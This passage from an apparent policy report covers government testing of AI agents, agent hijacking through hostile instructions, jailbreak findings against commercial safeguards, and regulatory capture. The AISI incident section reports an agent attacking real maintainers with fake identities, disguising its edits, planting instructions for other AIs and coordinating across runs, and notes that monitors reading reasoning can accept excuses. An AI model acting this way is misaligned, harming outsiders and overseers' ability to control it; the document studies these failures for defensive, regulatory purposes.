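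The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings. The coordinator honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as a team did. In at least 94% of team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, but in only 47–67% of those runs was the request in the agent's working context when it acted. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for running them again. Allowing only a lead to place the order fixed 47%, about the same as rerunning them.

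A lead worked well for the computing budget but hardly at all for group orders. Officials who read only *Aligning AI Teams* might require every team of agents to have a lead, though in some networks that rule would achieve nothing. Testers need to try a lead in the network that will use it. A lead or coordinator may not be possible where the agents belong to strangers, or where patients don't want one system to see everybody's records.

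Testing networks is also expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios once each with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, which would cost $6,800 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times, which would raise the cost to $136,000, or about 9% of the $1.5 million computing budget of the small testing body in the earlier illustration. A body of that size could test only a few networks a year, and should probably start with those that handle payments or patient care.

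### Hostile instructions

When the US centre tested DeepSeek's models, some agents followed malicious instructions in the material they had to read. The centre calls this agent hijacking. In the pensions office, a fraudster could send a letter with a hidden instruction to change somebody's bank details. The agent that reads letters might copy the instruction into its summary, and the agent that makes payments might follow it because the summary came from a trusted agent.

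The centre had already studied hijacking in early 2025, using simulated office agents. Attacks the testers designed for the particular model worked much more often than well-known ones. The risk also varied with what the attacker wanted the agent to do, so an average across attacks could hide a serious weakness. More attacks succeeded when the testers repeated them, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time.

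How much repetition raises the risk depends on why attacks fail. Suppose hostile letters succeed 10% of the time on average. If every letter has a 10% chance of working each time, a fraudster who sends one 25 times has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. If half the letters never work and the other half work 20% of the time, the average is still 10%, but a fraudster who sends a randomly chosen letter 25 times has only about a 50% chance. Testers can't distinguish these cases by trying each attack once, so they need to repeat the same attacks and report both the average success rate and the share of attacks that succeeded at least once.

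In a network, testers should plant the hostile text where an outsider could put it and follow how far it travels. Suppose the payment agent follows 2% of the hostile instructions it reads directly, but 30% of those that reach it through the reading agent's summaries. If the reading agent passes on 20% of the hostile instructions it reads, the fraudster succeeds 6% of the time, three times the rate testers would find by attacking the payment agent alone. Tracing the text also helps testers see where to repair the network, for example by having the payment agent confirm any change of bank details with a person.

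### When a test harms outsiders

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an agent in a hacking test had been attacking real people. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

AISI had been comparing two of its cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these choices as common practice in tests of the most advanced models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

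In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also attempted the hijacking described above by planting instructions for other AI systems to follow. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempts had harmed anyone, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented a worse outcome. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considered the behaviour severe.

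One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI had planned 122 separate runs but accidentally created a network. Contact between runs also affects the statistics. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, included actions beyond the scope of the test. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but it assumes that no run influenced another.

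Mistakes in the test contributed to the incident. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve within bounds. But the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and admitted it should have reconsidered sooner.

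Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in simulation, starting from the agent's running summary of its work just before the malicious submission. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said, with about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every replay with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

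Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in cases where they answered that attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but this may be partly because it more often recognised that its behaviour was being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

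The replays are strong evidence against judging an agent by its answers to questions, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then attack anyway. They also show that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept its excuses. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident at the company for that reason. Monitors should therefore check what an agent does, regardless of the reason it gives, and look for actions such as creating an account on an outside website.

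Besides monitoring tests as they run, AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access and checks beforehand that a model can solve the task in the intended way. It also began searching old tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Network controls are probably the most valuable of these changes, because they work even if the agent and the monitor both make mistakes.

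Controls can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A testing body should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before putting a model in it. Australia's government now offers guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

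### What governments need besides laboratory tests

Testers can build only the networks they think of. To understand those already in use, governments need to know which services depend on which models, what has gone wrong and who is responsible for each agent.

A dependence map would answer the first question by listing, for each important service, the model and version, the company that hosts it and what staff would do if the model stopped working. A health ministry might learn from the map that three of its four suppliers had built their products on the same model, so its risk was less spread out than it had thought. If testers found a flaw in that model, the ministry would know which hospitals to warn. The map would have to be confidential, since it would help attackers choose targets.

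No government appears to have published such a map for AI. The nearest equivalent may be the registers that banks and insurers in the European Union must keep of their contracts with technology suppliers. But those registers are organised by supplier and contract, so they may not show that two products use the same model.

Incident data would show how networks fail outside the laboratory. A useful report would name the agents and models involved, describe how the problem passed between them and include near misses. Governments also need figures on how much people use the systems to work out how often the systems fail. AISI could say that agents had misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs because it had a record of every run. Ten reports from hospitals would mean little if nobody knew how many tasks had gone well.

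Developers may miss some of their own incidents when they first search for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A government that receives an incident count from a developer should therefore ask how the company searched. Some countries now have incident-reporting laws, but the European Commission still had to write to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents they had had.

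Registration would identify who is responsible for an agent. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that agents have a public, traceable identity tied to a person or business. Without one, if an agent breaks a contract with a supplier, the supplier may not know who sent the agent or whom to sue. States solved a similar problem with companies by making them register an address where courts can reach them. Lawmakers might eventually let agents own property and be sued directly, which would also require a register.

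Under this proposal, anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid. A government could then shut a dangerous agent out of the market by revoking its registration, without finding every computer it ran on. Hadfield wrote when agents still needed constant supervision and left open whether that would change. Agents now work for days on their own, which makes the proposal more urgent.

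Registration would work better for honest businesses than for an agent like the one in AISI's test. Mythos 5 posed as several people, so nobody would have thought to look it up in a register of agents. Registration would help in such cases only if websites could also verify that an account belonged to a person, which would reduce privacy. Agents are also much easier to create than companies, and a user might start a thousand copies for one afternoon. It would be more practical to register the product and the business that deploys it, and have every copy carry the same identifier. Revocation is also risky, because switching off an agent that many services use could cause the collapse that a government wants to prevent. Officials would need the dependence map before they used that power.

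Governments have made little progress on registration. Hadfield found no register specifically for AI in the United States. China's registers of algorithms and chatbots are a start, but they don't show which agents work together or whom they act for. Governments could begin with the agents they buy. Without a new law, they can use procurement contracts to require suppliers to name the underlying model, report incidents and give each agent an identifier.

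## Exchanging knowledge with companies

Only companies have some of the knowledge about AI that governments need, and governments can get only part of it through contracts and registers. Companies also want things that only a government has. Both sides therefore have a reason to share knowledge even where no law requires it, though a testing body that learns mostly from companies may come to adopt their views.

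### What each side can offer

Developers have their models, records of how they trained them and logs of how customers use them. A developer reading its logs may notice that many people have started asking about the same poison before any of them does harm. Deployers know how AI performs in ordinary work. A hospital can find out which mistakes in AI summaries its doctors catch and which they miss, and the model's developer may never hear about either.

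Governments know more than companies do about who might misuse a model. An intelligence agency may know that a terrorist group has the ingredients for a weapon but is stuck on one step, so a model's help with that step matters more than help with the others. Governments can also use the law, for example to demand documents or protect employees who report a danger. A government testing body also sees the products of several competitors. OpenAI is unlikely to show Anthropic its unreleased safeguards, but AISI has tested both companies' safeguards, so its staff can try an attack that worked on one company's filters against the other's.

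Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, on a filter to detect nuclear misuse. The government supplied the weapons expertise and the company supplied the technical skills. Anthropic already uses the filter on customers' conversations and reports that early data suggests it works well. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they have neither the conversations nor the nuclear secrets needed to judge them.

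### Agreements and other channels

Scale AI and the US centre developed DualChem, the set of chemistry questions, under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a standard American contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The idea came from Scale's early contact with the centre, according to FedScoop. Scale had the skills and staff to build good tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together. They signed the agreement in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later, a long time given how often developers release models.

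NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) sets out the usual terms for joint research. NIST can contribute staff, equipment and laboratories but can't give its partner money. The partner can contribute the same resources as well as money, and may pay for NIST's share of the work. Each side can own what its employees invent, and the partner gets the first option to license NIST's inventions from the project. NIST can keep the partner's secrets, and some of the project's results, confidential for up to five years.

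These terms suit a testing body with a small budget, but they carry risks. A company could pay for research by the people who test its products, although NIST won't sign an agreement that gives it a conflict of interest. Five years of secrecy is also longer than the US centre has existed. An older NIST page describes a stricter practice, in which NIST protects results for up to one year and needs a laboratory director's approval to delay publication further. A year is still a long time in AI, so a testing body should agree on a publication date before the work starts.

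NIST also has a simpler research collaboration agreement. Under it, the partner can't provide funding and gets no option to license NIST's share of joint inventions, according to NIST. This form seems better for research with a developer whose models the centre tests. The full agreement is safer with a company like Scale, which builds tests, though the joint research may also help Scale find future business. Its head of policy told FedScoop that it could build such benchmarks "over and over again" for any subject the government cared about.

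Companies and governments can also lend each other staff. Under NIST's joint research agreements, each side's researchers can work at the other's site. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, reports that longer loans, or secondments, are common in Britain and Singapore, and that Canada aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. An engineer on loan can explain in an afternoon what an official might need weeks to work out from documents. But the testing body loses that knowledge when the engineer leaves, unless its own staff have learned to do the work. It could pair each visitor with a permanent employee and ask that employee to run the next test alone.

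A consortium lets many organisations join on the same terms, which reduces favouritism. But companies are unlikely to reveal secrets in front of competitors, so consortia are better for working on shared methods than for exchanging findings about a particular product. Members may also use their place in a government project as advertising. The model consortium agreement from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, therefore states that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products under the agreement and won't endorse them.

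Industry bodies can share what one company has learned from working with the government with companies that haven't done so. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear filter with the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers of the most advanced models, so other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. Some bodies also write assessment methods. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found to turn international standards into practical assessments. Developers know a lot about what testers can realistically measure, but they have a motive to leave out tests their models would fail. Appia plans to make its specifications open, which would let a testing body try them on a model and see what they miss.

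### What government testers found in developers' safeguards

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the US centre and AISI had found in their products. The accounts are among the most detailed public descriptions of how government testing has changed commercial AI systems.

The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped the centre's staff understand how the product worked before they attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws. At first they thought other protections would stop attackers from using either one, but they then combined the flaws with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer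 on websites the customer had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The centre needed both security and machine-learning skills on one team, because an ordinary security tester might have dismissed the flaws as harmless and a machine-learning specialist might never have found them. It also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, which suggests that testing bodies should use the best available models in their own work.

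AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems so AISI could follow up on its findings.

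AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its filters. A test of the model alone would have missed some of the weaknesses, because they came from the way OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material pass in or out unfiltered.

By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts during the tests. An ordinary attacker who set off so many warnings would probably be banned before finding a working jailbreak. Bans are less effective against someone who can keep opening new accounts or who learns a finished jailbreak from somebody else.

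US and UK government testers also examined several versions of the filters that protect Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the weaknesses they found. Some attacks gave the filters false information, and others disguised a harmful request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic fixed several of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak revealed a more general problem, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

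The redesign is probably the most valuable result in either account. If a company blocks only the exact attack that testers report, an attacker can change a few details and try again. A testing body should therefore ask what the company changed, then test the repair with new attacks of the same kind. The testers also built software that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it was effective. AISI's automated method from February 2026 still produced jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so testing was still needed after the repairs of 2025.

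Both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing open and responsive. They give only one repair time, for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and omit how many weaknesses remained. Neither compares how long a skilled attacker needed before and after the repairs. UK AISI and NIST both welcomed the accounts and referred readers to the companies' websites for the details. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a testing body could safely publish the number of serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer had fixed after 90 days, and whether the testers had checked those fixes.

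### Singapore's pilot with companies that use AI

Developers can fix a model or its filters, but many failures come from how a deployer connects the model to its own data and software. Singapore launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn about these failures. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

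By May the pilot had matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing companies (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Some pairs found each other, and AI Verify Foundation introduced the rest. About half of the organisations were based in Singapore and the others in eight other jurisdictions. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Twelve applications served staff and five served the public. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and a system that summarised hospital reports.

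Each pair first chose the risks that mattered for its application. Most deployers worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers, and many also wanted to check for harmful content or breaches of their industry's rules. Testers compared the job-screening tool's results by sex and race, and also counted how often the airport chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Public benchmarks were little use for questions about a company's own documents, so testers mostly wrote new questions, adapted old records or used models to invent unusual situations.

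Thirteen of the 17 pairs had serious trouble finding suitable test data. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, partly because the pairs had spent so much time deciding what to test. A chatbot that made no dangerous mistakes in 300 tries could still make them in nearly 1% of conversations, or almost 100 times a day if it had 10,000 conversations daily.

Testers can also get such calculations wrong. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, a testing company, wrote that about 10,000 prompts per type of risk would catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing such a failure at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. Governments that learn from companies still need their own statisticians, because an official who copied the lower figure into a standard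 would require only about a ninth of the necessary testing.

The Changi General Hospital project showed the value of testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. The hospital's system extracted facts from medical reports and used them to recommend follow-up care. The usual test compares the finished summary with a doctor's version. Softserve, the testing company, also checked the extracted facts against the doctor's, then applied the medical guideline's decision rules to them to see what the system should have recommended. The hospital can then tell whether it needs to improve the extraction or, if the facts were right but the recommendation was wrong, a later step.

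Doctors also had to decide which mistakes mattered. An automatic score may give every fact in a summary equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps can be useless even if everything else is correct. Most of the pilot's tests used human reviewers, most used a model as a judge, and at least ten used both. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, so a medium-sized company could run a test like this, though not necessarily a thorough one.

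### What Singapore learned

IMDA and the foundation wanted to know how deployers chose risks, how testers designed tests and what obstacles they met, and deliberately did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to find volunteers, since a bank might not let outsiders test its chatbot if the results went to a government office. But it also meant that Singapore learned much more from the pilot about how to test applications than about how safe they were.

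IMDA used the lessons in a draft starter kit, a voluntary guide to testing for invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. In July 2025 it turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox, which in regulation means a programme in which companies try out products with guidance from officials. The sealed computer environments in which testers run agents are also called sandboxes, but they are unrelated.

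In the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, deployers and testers agree on their own commercial terms, and the government may pay part of the cost. The foundation must be able to learn something new from the AI application, for example because it uses agents or comes from an industry the pilot didn't cover. The deployer and tester finish testing within three months and publish a case study of their methods and difficulties, without the results. They don't receive a certificate. Singapore's other regulators can observe unless a participant refuses.

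The programme had tested 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The latest group had 13 pairs, so the total apparently includes the pilot's 17. If so, the permanent sandbox added fewer applications in ten months than the pilot tested in about three. The newer applications included a hiring agent, a chatbot that advises young doctors on treatment and medicine doses, and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children.

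Readers can't tell from case studies without results whether such products are safe. Singapore could learn more without exposing individual companies if the foundation collected the results and published only totals, such as how many applications leaked private data in their first test and how many still did after repairs. With only 30 volunteers, the totals wouldn't represent all deployers, and the foundation would have to avoid categories so small that readers could identify a company. IMDA would still learn from the totals which risks deserved more attention.

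Singapore is already using lessons from the sandbox more widely. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, based partly on this work (EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). In October IMDA released a starter kit for agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reads and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). The same approach helped at Changi General Hospital, and it is more important for agents because they can do damage before they produce a final answer.

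Singapore also created a scheme to accredit testing companies, which AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists among October's measures. The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical skill, finances, track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation lasts 12 months and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. The published criteria don't mention financial independence from the companies being tested. This is a serious omission because testing companies join the sandbox partly to meet customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient with the companies they test.

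Singapore's government also ran a separate sandbox with Google to study how AI agents behave in real settings, and published the outcome in May 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that the trial found strong potential for automation and public services, along with risks to oversight, privacy and cybersecurity. Government agencies saw this evidence first-hand, unlike the results of the assurance sandbox. But the trial involved only one developer, so it would be a poor basis for rules that apply to Google's competitors.

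### When the regulator takes part

European sandboxes give officials a larger role. As passed in 2024, Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, which supervises the work, explains what the law requires and can stop the testing if it finds serious risks. The authority then writes a report on the results and lessons, and the company can use this report to help show that it complies. The company remains liable for harm to others, but authorities won't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith.

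The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets companies experiment in its Supercharged Sandbox before a product reaches customers, and runs an AI Live Testing programme for companies ready to use AI in real markets. Live testing can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, such as customers misunderstanding a chatbot's advice about debt. It can also harm customers, so the FCA needs to agree with each company in advance how many people a trial can affect and what would stop it.

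A regulator can learn more about each product from the European and British programmes than from Singapore's assurance sandbox, but they demand more of its staff, who have to work with companies individually. Von Knebel estimates that a sandbox programme often costs six figures or more. Companies admitted to a sandbox receive advice their competitors don't, and in Europe they also get some protection from fines. An authority can reduce this unfairness by publishing the general advice it gave, so that other companies can follow it too.

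Participants may also present their admission to a sandbox as the regulator's approval. FF News' *Aveni Proves Real-time Agent Assurance in FCA’s Inaugural Supercharged Sandbox* is an announcement from Aveni, which sells a product for checking AI agents. The headline could easily make a bank think the FCA had confirmed that the product worked, but the announcement is Aveni's own account of its pilot. Regulators could require participants to state in their announcements what the regulator did and didn't check.

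Officials learn little from a sandbox in the long run if each team takes its notes when it leaves. In a chapter of UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Zandermann recommends evidence libraries that record precedents, failures and corrective actions. Even a new authority could start such a library. An official dealing with a second hospital chatbot could then see what went wrong with the first and whether the fix worked.

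### How companies can capture a regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees at the public's expense. It usually leads to weaker rules than the public needs, but it can also produce rules that are worse than none, such as rules that keep out competitors. An advisory body makes no rules, but companies can still gain from its favourable test results. Von Knebel distinguishes material, cultural and informational capture.

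Material capture works through money and jobs. In the United States, for example, drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. As reliance on those fees grew, approvals became faster, but more drugs later came off the market for safety reasons. This is a reason to worry about a testing body that depends on developers for money or free computing, though it doesn't prove that the fees caused the withdrawals. Warning signs of material capture include a delay in publishing bad results about a major funder, or milder findings from a tester who is about to join the company being tested.

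The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators more lenient. Some studies find that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to be competent and strict. But commissioners who later went to work in industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. The risk of leniency therefore seems greatest shortly before an official leaves. A testing body could require staff to report job talks with a developer immediately, and take them off work on that developer's models the same day.

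Many governments also use cooling-off periods, during which former officials can't work for companies they oversaw. These periods make public jobs less attractive to the people a testing body needs. The body could pay leavers while they wait, but in the earlier illustrative budget, where a specialist costs $300,000 a year, paying three leavers for six months each would cost $450,000, more than the whole reserve. A cheaper rule would let people take the new job but bar them for a year from dealing with their former colleagues or using what they learned about their new employer's competitors.

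Cultural capture is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone offering officials anything. Officials may see developers as people like themselves, defer to them because they are successful, or avoid upsetting people they have come to like. Testing bodies are especially exposed. They hire from developers, and Anthropic says it was in daily contact with government testers during critical periods. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) describes the country's policy as working "hand-in-hand" with industry to create frameworks and tools. This approach can produce practical rules, but officials who designed a framework with a company may be slow to admit it has failed.

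Testers may be losing their independence if they accept a developer's definition of a serious risk without considering others, or dismiss outside critics before checking their evidence. A testing body can rotate which developers its staff work with and have someone who has no contact with the company review each report. It can also remove model names from a sample of transcripts before staff score them. If the scores change when staff know which company made the model, something other than the evidence is affecting their judgement.

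In informational capture, companies control what officials know. They may send an agency more technical documents than it can review, or show it only the evidence that suits them, and every document can still be accurate. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of a safeguard and sends the government only the three that the safeguard passed. Officials who can't run their own tests, or don't know to ask about the other seven, will probably conclude that the safeguard works. A government has reason to worry if all the figures in its report come from the company, or if it studies only questions it can answer with the company's data.

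The best protection against misleading or incomplete information from a company is to have several sources. A testing body can repeat some of the company's tests, compare its claims with those of competitors, and ask customers, academics and former employees what the company left out. Outside panels help only if their members have different interests. The EU's expert group on AI guidelines had four ethicists among its 52 members, and critics accused it of dropping firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to please industry. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups to prepare evidence for its hearings. Similar funding could also work for AI, since few charities can afford the experts that a developer employs.

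Publication rules can reveal all three kinds of capture. Two regulators in Peru publish a table of the comments they received on each proposed rule, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment. A testing body could do the same with developers' comments on its draft reports. If a developer asked it to remove a finding, readers would see the request and the reason for the decision, without any dangerous technical details. The body should also publish its income, its staff's recent employers and any free services it receives.

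### Why distance has a cost

A testing body that kept developers at a distance would avoid many of these risks, but it would learn much less. AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards using prototypes and internal information that ordinary attackers couldn't see. Both companies say repeated work with the same testers found more than a single test could. Engineers are also more likely to admit a problem early to people they know and trust.

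Regulators that keep their distance from companies can still lose their independence. Von Knebel argues that poorly funded regulators are the easiest to capture, because they have to rely on companies for information and staff. An agency that can't run its own tests has to trust what developers write, even if it never meets them. Close contact is safer for an agency that can check what it hears, so governments should build their own testing skills before they rely heavily on partnerships.

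Companies in voluntary partnerships can still put strong pressure on testers, because they can stop cooperating. A testing body that fears this may soften its reports without anyone asking it to. AISI's experience suggests the fear can be exaggerated. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. OpenAI might not have treated a smaller country's testers so well, because a developer loses less by refusing them. Those testers could protect themselves by testing jointly with other governments, so that a company unhappy with one report would have to stop cooperating with all of them.

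## Using test results in regulation

To act fairly on a test result, officials need a threshold for when results call for action, a named person or office that decides, a list of what the decision-maker may do, and a way for the developer to contest the finding. Governments have put much more work into producing scores than into any of these.

### From a score to a decision

A threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a number. Suppose a government decides that any model able to solve a hardened cyber range in more than 10% of runs should go first to vetted users. A new model solves it in 3 of 20 runs, or 15%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The government would restrict the model if it went by the best estimate, but if it wanted to be confident that the rate exceeds 10%, it would let the release go ahead or ask for many more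 runs. Either rule is defensible, but officials who haven't chosen one in advance will have to debate it while a company waits to launch.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that a review should end in one of five outcomes: permission to proceed, permission with conditions, a limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a law that the government names. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. If the government hadn't decided by the end of the review period, the developer could release the model. That default would prevent endless delay, but it would also reward a developer that answered questions slowly, so the review period should start only when testers have the access they asked for.

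Security officials may object that publishing a threshold would help companies tune their models to stay just below it. De Mooy points out that the American government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and computer performance limits in its export rules while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how the government reached its judgements. Reviews of drugs, vehicles and building projects also combine published criteria with records that courts or outside experts can eventually examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

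The table shows how four governments' arrangements for the most capable models compared in late 2026.

| | Threshold | Who decides | Possible responses | Ways to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Secret | The National Security Agency's director decides which models to review; nobody is publicly named to decide on release | Early government access; others unpublished | None published |
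| European Union | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | European Commission | Repairs, restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines | Hearing, then the EU's Court of Justice |
| United Kingdom | The developer's own | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses; official warnings to others | Discussion with AISI |
| China | Published pass marks, plus officials' own checks | Cyberspace Administration | Registration, or revision and another attempt | General administrative law |

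### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a four-part process.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days. Finally, they work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which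 get the model before everybody else.

The 30-day period is the most useful part of the order for a testing body. It is about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum in the European Code of Practice and much more than outside testers usually get. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

The order sets a threshold for which models to review and names who decides, but it doesn't explain what the government may do if a covered model looks too dangerous to release. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit, and another states that the order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court. A developer that disagreed with the NSA's classification would therefore have to persuade the NSA to change it. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor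 at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a biological virus would fall below the threshold.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The first serious test of the American approach came ten days later, and officials used a different law. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it point out flaws in software, and their report reached the government.

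On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

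This kind of letter lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that a transaction needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

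Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Before Fable 5's launch, testers, including the US government, AISI and private parties, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Officials therefore had test results, but they apparently had no rule connecting those results to their 12 June decision.

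Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with other models, which officials should have wanted done first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have known something it didn't share. Because the government never published its reasons, outsiders have only Anthropic's side of the argument.

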